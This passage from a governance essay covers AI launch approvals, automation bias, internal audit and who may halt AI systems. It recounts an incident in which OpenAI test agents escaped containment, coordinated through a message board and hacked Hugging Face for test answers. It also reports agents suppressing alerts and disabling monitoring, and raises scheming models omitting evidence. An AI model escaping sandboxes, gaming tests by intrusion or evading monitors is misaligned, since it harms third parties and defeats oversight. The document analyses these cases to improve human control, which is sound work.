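The most useful sign of a real review is a question whose answer could have stopped the launch. For example, a reviewer might ask whether anyone tested the safeguards on the final model or only on an earlier version. The institution should be able to show that the team answered before the launch and that the approver read the answer.

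Conditions and delays are good evidence of a real review if they changed the system or its use. A two-week launch delay during which nobody reads the file shouldn't count. Coast would have scored well on a simple count of conditions because it imposed one. The courts' administrators avoid this problem by defining which changes count as substantive. A company could do the same, for example by recording that an approver cut the number of users or made the team repeat a failed test.

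Comparing the time each approver spends with the length of the file can help identify a rubber stamp. Kutz cites an earlier finding that some ethics boards spent only one or two minutes on a review. At two minutes a page, a 300-page system card takes ten hours to read. An executive who approves it after a one-hour meeting is relying on somebody's summary. That may be reasonable, depending on who wrote the summary and whether anyone checked it.

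Some dissent is also a sign of a real review. If each of Coast's members had voted no 1% of the time, its 2,492 votes would have included about 25 dissents instead of one. Unanimity is harder to interpret when members talk before they vote, unless they wrote down their verdicts before the discussion.

Planted errors give the strongest evidence, and give it quickly. The reviewer in the earlier worked example catches 70% of dangerous systems. If this reviewer catches planted flaws at the same rate, the chance of missing three in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so three planted flaws can reveal more about a reviewer than 30 years of launches can.

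A company could do this by giving the approvers a file in which someone has swapped a test result for one from an older model, or removed a test that the model failed. Whoever plants the error must reveal it before the decision takes effect. The error should resemble the mistakes that real teams make, since approvers who learn to spot forged licences may still miss a badly designed test. The approvers should know in advance that some files will contain planted errors. Dueber complained that the government had "hoodwinked" Coast, and senior people who feel tricked may try to end the practice.

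### When AI writes the evidence

Approvers increasingly read material that an AI system has drafted or checked. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, includes a review by Claude. People often accept a machine's suggestion even when they have enough information to see it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on a person to supervise an algorithm. He concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that the policies do harm, because having a human involved makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

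Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

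Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had this training. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, though the trial was small and the patients were fictional.

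Another 2025 experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, is the most relevant to the design of an approval form. Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An approver who has to write a long justification for every objection will probably object less, so an objection should take only one line, and the team that wants the launch should have to answer it.

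None of these experiments involved executives deciding on a launch, and an approver with weeks may do better than a doctor with a few minutes per case. Still, they suggest that a person's signature on an AI-written summary adds little by itself. Approvers could read the original results of a few important tests and write down a provisional view before opening the summary. Some of the planted errors should be in the AI-written parts of the file. If the model under review helped write the file, someone should also prepare a version without its help, because a misaligned model could have left things out on purpose.

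### Internal audit

The people who plant the errors and read the old files can't be the approvers or the team that wants the launch. Large companies usually have an internal audit department for this kind of work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal audit as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, typically to its audit committee.

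Internal auditors, as in the EU's code of practice, check both the people responsible for the risks and the specialists who monitor them, and take no part in running the business. At an AI company, they might pull the files from the last five launches and find out who opened each file, which questions went unanswered and whether the conditions are still in force.

Gomez and colleagues sort what such a team could examine at an AI company into three kinds:

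| Subject | Example | Cost | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the danger tests reflect how the model really behaves? | High | Fast |
| The systems around it | Do access controls and monitoring work in practice? | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Can anyone override a release decision, and does the board find out? | Low | Slowest |

An audit of governance is the cheapest and most direct way to expose a rubber stamp, but it would miss some serious problems. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms. An auditor would never have noticed this from meeting minutes alone, but might have found it in an afternoon by sending a forbidden request through one of the platforms.

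Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team with a permanent head inside the company and specialists from outside. The company can limit who sees its most sensitive secrets, and the outsiders bring independence and skills the company lacks. Gomez and colleagues also suggest reviewing different subjects on different schedules. With a release every 110 days, an annual audit of safeguards would come after about three launches.

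Schuett warns that senior management can capture the auditors. A chief executive can do this by controlling the team's budget, steering it towards harmless subjects, releasing records slowly or "correcting" drafts before the directors see them, without ever ordering a favourable report. Auditors who hope for a better job elsewhere in the company also have a reason to please management.

The directors can prevent much of this by appointing the head of audit, setting the team's pay and budget, approving its plan and receiving its drafts at the same time as management. NASA similarly protects its technical authorities with separate funding and appraisals. The problem is harder when the board itself is the rubber stamp, because the auditors report to the people they would have to expose. Giving an outside evaluator the right to read the audit reports would provide some protection.

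Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so this link doesn't prove that audit caused the improvement. AI auditors would also have fewer established standards to check against than accountants do. Still, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks give internal audit no role, so the industry could start by giving it one.

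### A checklist, tried on Anthropic

Anthropic is a fair company to test because it publishes more about its approvals than most developers do. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer are the approvers.

| Question | Anthropic's public record |
|---|---|
| Do objections reach the approvers? | Yes, they receive the internal comments, which stay private |
| Do launches come with real conditions? | Yes, such as the filters on Fable 5 |
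| Has the company delayed anything? | Yes, including general releases in November 2026 |
| How long do the approvers spend on a file? | Unknown |
| Have the two approvers ever disagreed? | Unknown |
| Do they catch errors in the file? | At least one got past them |
| Does anyone independent check the approvals? | An outside firm checks the main procedures about once a year, but not the quality of decisions |

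The first three answers are much better than Coast's. However, Anthropic chose which delays to announce, and outsiders can't tell which conditions came from the approvers and which the team had already planned.

The error is the most informative entry. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no." The company's internal review missed the mistake, and METR later caught it. Nobody had planted it, but it tested the internal review as a planted mistake would. One miss doesn't make a reviewer a rubber stamp, since even the reviewer in the worked example misses 30% of dangerous systems.

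Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer, the highest score of the twelve companies. They based that score on a detailed description of the post, which doesn't show how often the officer says no. Anthropic could publish an annual count, as the surveillance court's administrators do, of how many launches reached the two executives and how many were approved as proposed, changed, sent back or withdrawn. Those totals would be of little use to a competitor or a criminal.

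## Who may stop a system after approval

An annual count of approved and refused launches omits models that are never proposed for launch. Developers train and test models for months before anyone approves a release, and some models are never released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

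A model can do harm even if it has no customers. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic considered the danger that a model could use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their best systems for internal use, because automating their own research could put them further ahead of competitors.

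Developers also switch off safeguards during some tests to find out what a model can do without them. The riskiest version of a model may therefore be running long before anyone approves its release, so the people who see it misbehave need the power to stop it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with their safeguards reduced. The AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task with little supervision) were confined to an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

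The table follows the account in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent use an improvised message board, and had seen forbidden internet access | The work continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and to the evaluation behind it | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't required |
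| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and later rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Responders had blocked the weaknesses they knew about | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
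| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI came closest to stopping in time on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders already knew the agents were using the message board to move through the network. The evaluation was a hacking test, so hacking may have looked normal to them. OpenAI hasn't explained the advice, and Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company published none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger, worried about the consequences of stopping or doubted that they had the authority.

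The restart on 7 July was a worse decision, because by then OpenAI knew that an internal service had been under hostile control. But the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the flaws they had found without learning why the agents had been looking for flaws. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

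Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI made the connection, according to the broadcaster KQED. Fortune (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery a week after the event. According to the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

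Even then, OpenAI needed more than one order to stop the models. It halted the evaluation on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work on that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had missed, which shows why an organisation has to know where every copy of a model is running if it wants to stop it quickly.

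### What the board's committee knew

In late July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was overseeing the company's review of the incident. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decisions of May, June and early July. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose this in its annual report.

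The SSC's power to halt a release would have been little use here, since nobody was planning to release the main model. Its mandate also covers safety practices during development, so the committee could have asked how OpenAI contained its test models. Part-time directors can't watch an evaluation over a weekend, but they can decide beforehand who may stop one and insist on hearing about every serious escape within a day.

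OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models that only staff use, but its newer Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models that outsiders use. Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise the company for breaking the newer framework. The rules with the clearest legal force are therefore weakest for internal use, where this incident happened.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

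OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI's automated monitors now check the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

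In June the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new 30-minute rule reverses that burden of proof by requiring someone to show that it is safe to continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which weren't running on these evaluations, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The estimate depends partly on hindsight, since the company improved the monitors after studying this incident. Better monitors also help only if the people who receive the alerts are willing to stop the work, and OpenAI didn't act on an alert it had in June.

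Monitors can fail too. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An employee who notices something odd should therefore be able to stop a run even when no alarm has gone off. The team that saw the message board in May had noticed something odd without an alarm.

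### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

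The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These are allegations, and the incidents may range from trivial to severe. But if the number is roughly right, staff had many chances to practise stopping a run before and after July, and the details of those decisions would show whether the new rules work.

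OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI missed warnings from its own systems. This allegation is the part of the case that matters most for deciding who may stop a run.

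Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger sum. Either way, the order would probably affect OpenAI's behaviour more than the penalties would.

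A court can force a company to set up a proper procedure for stopping a run, but it can't act fast enough to stop one itself. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the complaint came four months later.

### Reviewing a model before staff use it

Anthropic's earliest known incident, in which a model got into a real outside system during a test, happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to Casar. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Similarly, OpenAI had made its own discovery after an announcement by Hugging Face.

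Anthropic does more than OpenAI to explain its internal models to outsiders. Its August 2026 risk report covers the unreleased model as well as public ones, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a lot that it didn't have to. But a periodic report can't control how staff use a model from day to day, so Anthropic relies on earlier checks for that, such as the 24-hour review before staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview.

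Although that review missed the model's most concerning behaviours, it was worth doing, since a day's delay does little harm and some problems will show up within a day. But the people who monitor a model after approval need to be able to withdraw it, because they will sometimes know more than those who approved it.

Anthropic has since improved its monitoring, strengthened its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. In October 2026 it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. A blanket suspension means nobody has to recognise each dangerous run in time, but it makes some tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave online.

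### A team and an overseeing board

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, proposed a more permanent arrangement a year before these incidents. They define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. In their worst case, a company does its AI research with a "scheming" system, which secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. The system could use its access to gather resources and influence its successors.

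Under one proposal, two separate bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review. The company would test a system for scheming before staff could use it, set out who may use it and for what, and share a description of it with selected staff and government agencies.

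A company with two bodies can separate the power to stop a system from the power to restart it. The team would watch the systems every day, so it should be able to stop one immediately. The board would be further from the work and have more time, so it could approve risky internal uses and decide when a stopped system may resume. At a company with only one body, the people who stopped a run might have to decide whether to restart it while colleagues pressed them to resume.

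The Hugging Face incident exposes a gap in the proposal. A company could argue that a model under evaluation isn't yet deployed, even internally, and so needs no approval. But OpenAI's agents escaped during tests meant to inform decisions about safeguards, so an approver who waited for the results would have been too late to prevent the escape. Dangerous tests should therefore need approval as well, at least when they involve hacking and the developer has removed the model's safeguards.

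A second weakness is that Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, which can ignore them. Laws might already cover more than companies assume. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to mean more than a public or commercial release. That reading would protect people only if a regulator or court adopted it.

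### Why stopping should be easier than starting

Different people should decide whether to start a risky system and whether to stop it. A senior person should make the decision to start, because it can usually wait and involves weighing benefits against dangers for people outside the company. A decision to stop may be urgent, and the person who sees the danger first is often junior. If that person has to find an executive at night, the harm may be done before the executive understands the problem.

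Whoever approved a system is also badly placed to order it stopped. An executive who has announced a launch will be very conscious of the losses from reversing it, and would also have to admit an error.

Aircraft carriers show that a large organisation can give almost everyone the power to stop its operations. Senior officers on US carriers decide when to fly, but the most junior sailor on the flight deck can suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied carriers at sea for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* and found that sailors who stopped operations wrongly might face criticism but no penalty, and that those who were right often received public praise.

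Sailors have used this freedom to speak up even when doing so disrupted flights. Landau and Chisholm (1995), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool. The next day the seaman was the guest of honour at a ceremony on deck, although his carelessness had caused the delay.

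One story can't show how often sailors stay silent, and the figure from airlines is less flattering. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast or badly positioned near the ground, and at many airlines either pilot can call for this. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study found that crews break off only about 3% of the landings where the rules require it. Most of the others end safely, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule. OpenAI's staff may have learned something similar from earlier escapes that did no visible harm.

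### The cost of false stops

If anyone can stop a run, people will stop some harmless ones. Suppose a company gets 100 serious alerts, of which one is real. Staff clear 80 of the false ones within 30 minutes and pause work for the remaining 20 alerts, including the real one. The company has paused 20 times to catch one real escape, so the rule is worthwhile if an undetected escape would cost more than 20 pauses. The July break-in almost certainly cost OpenAI more than that. It led to a pause in training, which the company said had "significant cost", and then to a lawsuit.

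The same rule can be too strict for a product that people depend on. Switching off a public model can leave a hospital or a business without a service it relies on, while pausing an internal test delays some researchers. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access within hours. For public systems, an on-call employee should be able to halt a rollout, restrict a dangerous feature or restore the previous version without anyone else's approval. Switching off the whole service could require a second person's approval, as long as that person is always reachable and the shutdown can go ahead if they don't respond.

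Too many false alarms also make people careless. A company should track unnecessary stops and improve the monitors that cause them. It shouldn't penalize employees for these stops, since they will then wait until they are certain before stopping a system again.

### Protecting the people who stop

An employee who halts a colleague's experiment loses the company money and may annoy the person who decides on their promotion. A written right to halt an experiment doesn't help much if using it damages the employee's career.

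The most important protection is a rule that nobody is penalized for stopping a system in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. As at NASA, the manager of the stopped project shouldn't appraise the person who stopped it or set their pay. The form for stopping a system should take a minute to fill in, and a longer explanation can wait until the system is no longer running.

Staff also need practice at stopping a system. A company can run drills in which a monitor raises a planted alarm and managers see whether the person on call stops the run. Drills would also reveal technical problems, such as the copy of the model that OpenAI took until 29 July to shut down. If nobody has stopped anything for a year, managers should find out why before concluding that nothing went wrong.

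People outside the company sometimes see the danger first, as Hugging Face did. They can't be given the power to switch off another company's model, but they should have a phone number that reaches someone who has it. That person should treat a credible report from a victim like a serious alert, and pause the work if they can't quickly rule out that it's connected to the report.

### Who may restart

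Restarting a stopped system should require a new approval, which should be harder to get than the first because there is now a reason for concern about it. The person who decides should be at least as senior as the original approver and shouldn't run the delayed project. The team that wants to restart the system should have to explain what went wrong, why, and what would show that the repair works.

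The approver should also hear directly from whoever stopped the system and ask whether other teams have seen anything similar. Asking this on 7 July could have brought together the team that saw the message board in May, the responders who traced it in June and the leaders who knew only about the damaged service. The leaders might still have restarted the evaluations, but they would have known that the agents had been cooperating and getting onto the internet for weeks.

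The person who stopped the system shouldn't have a permanent veto over the restart. Otherwise one worried engineer could hold up a project indefinitely, and managers would soon try to take away the power to stop systems. If the engineer still objects after hearing the explanation, the decision should move up a level, and whoever overrules the objection should sign a written reason. For the most dangerous models, the board's safety committee should receive both the objection and the reply before the restart.

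When nobody can find the cause of a problem, the company can restart the system in a smaller form, with fewer agents, no outside connections and someone monitoring it, and expand it only if the problem doesn't return. OpenAI did something similar when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller experiments. Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August, two days after describing it as still on hold. OpenAI should publish who approved the restart and what evidence changed their mind.
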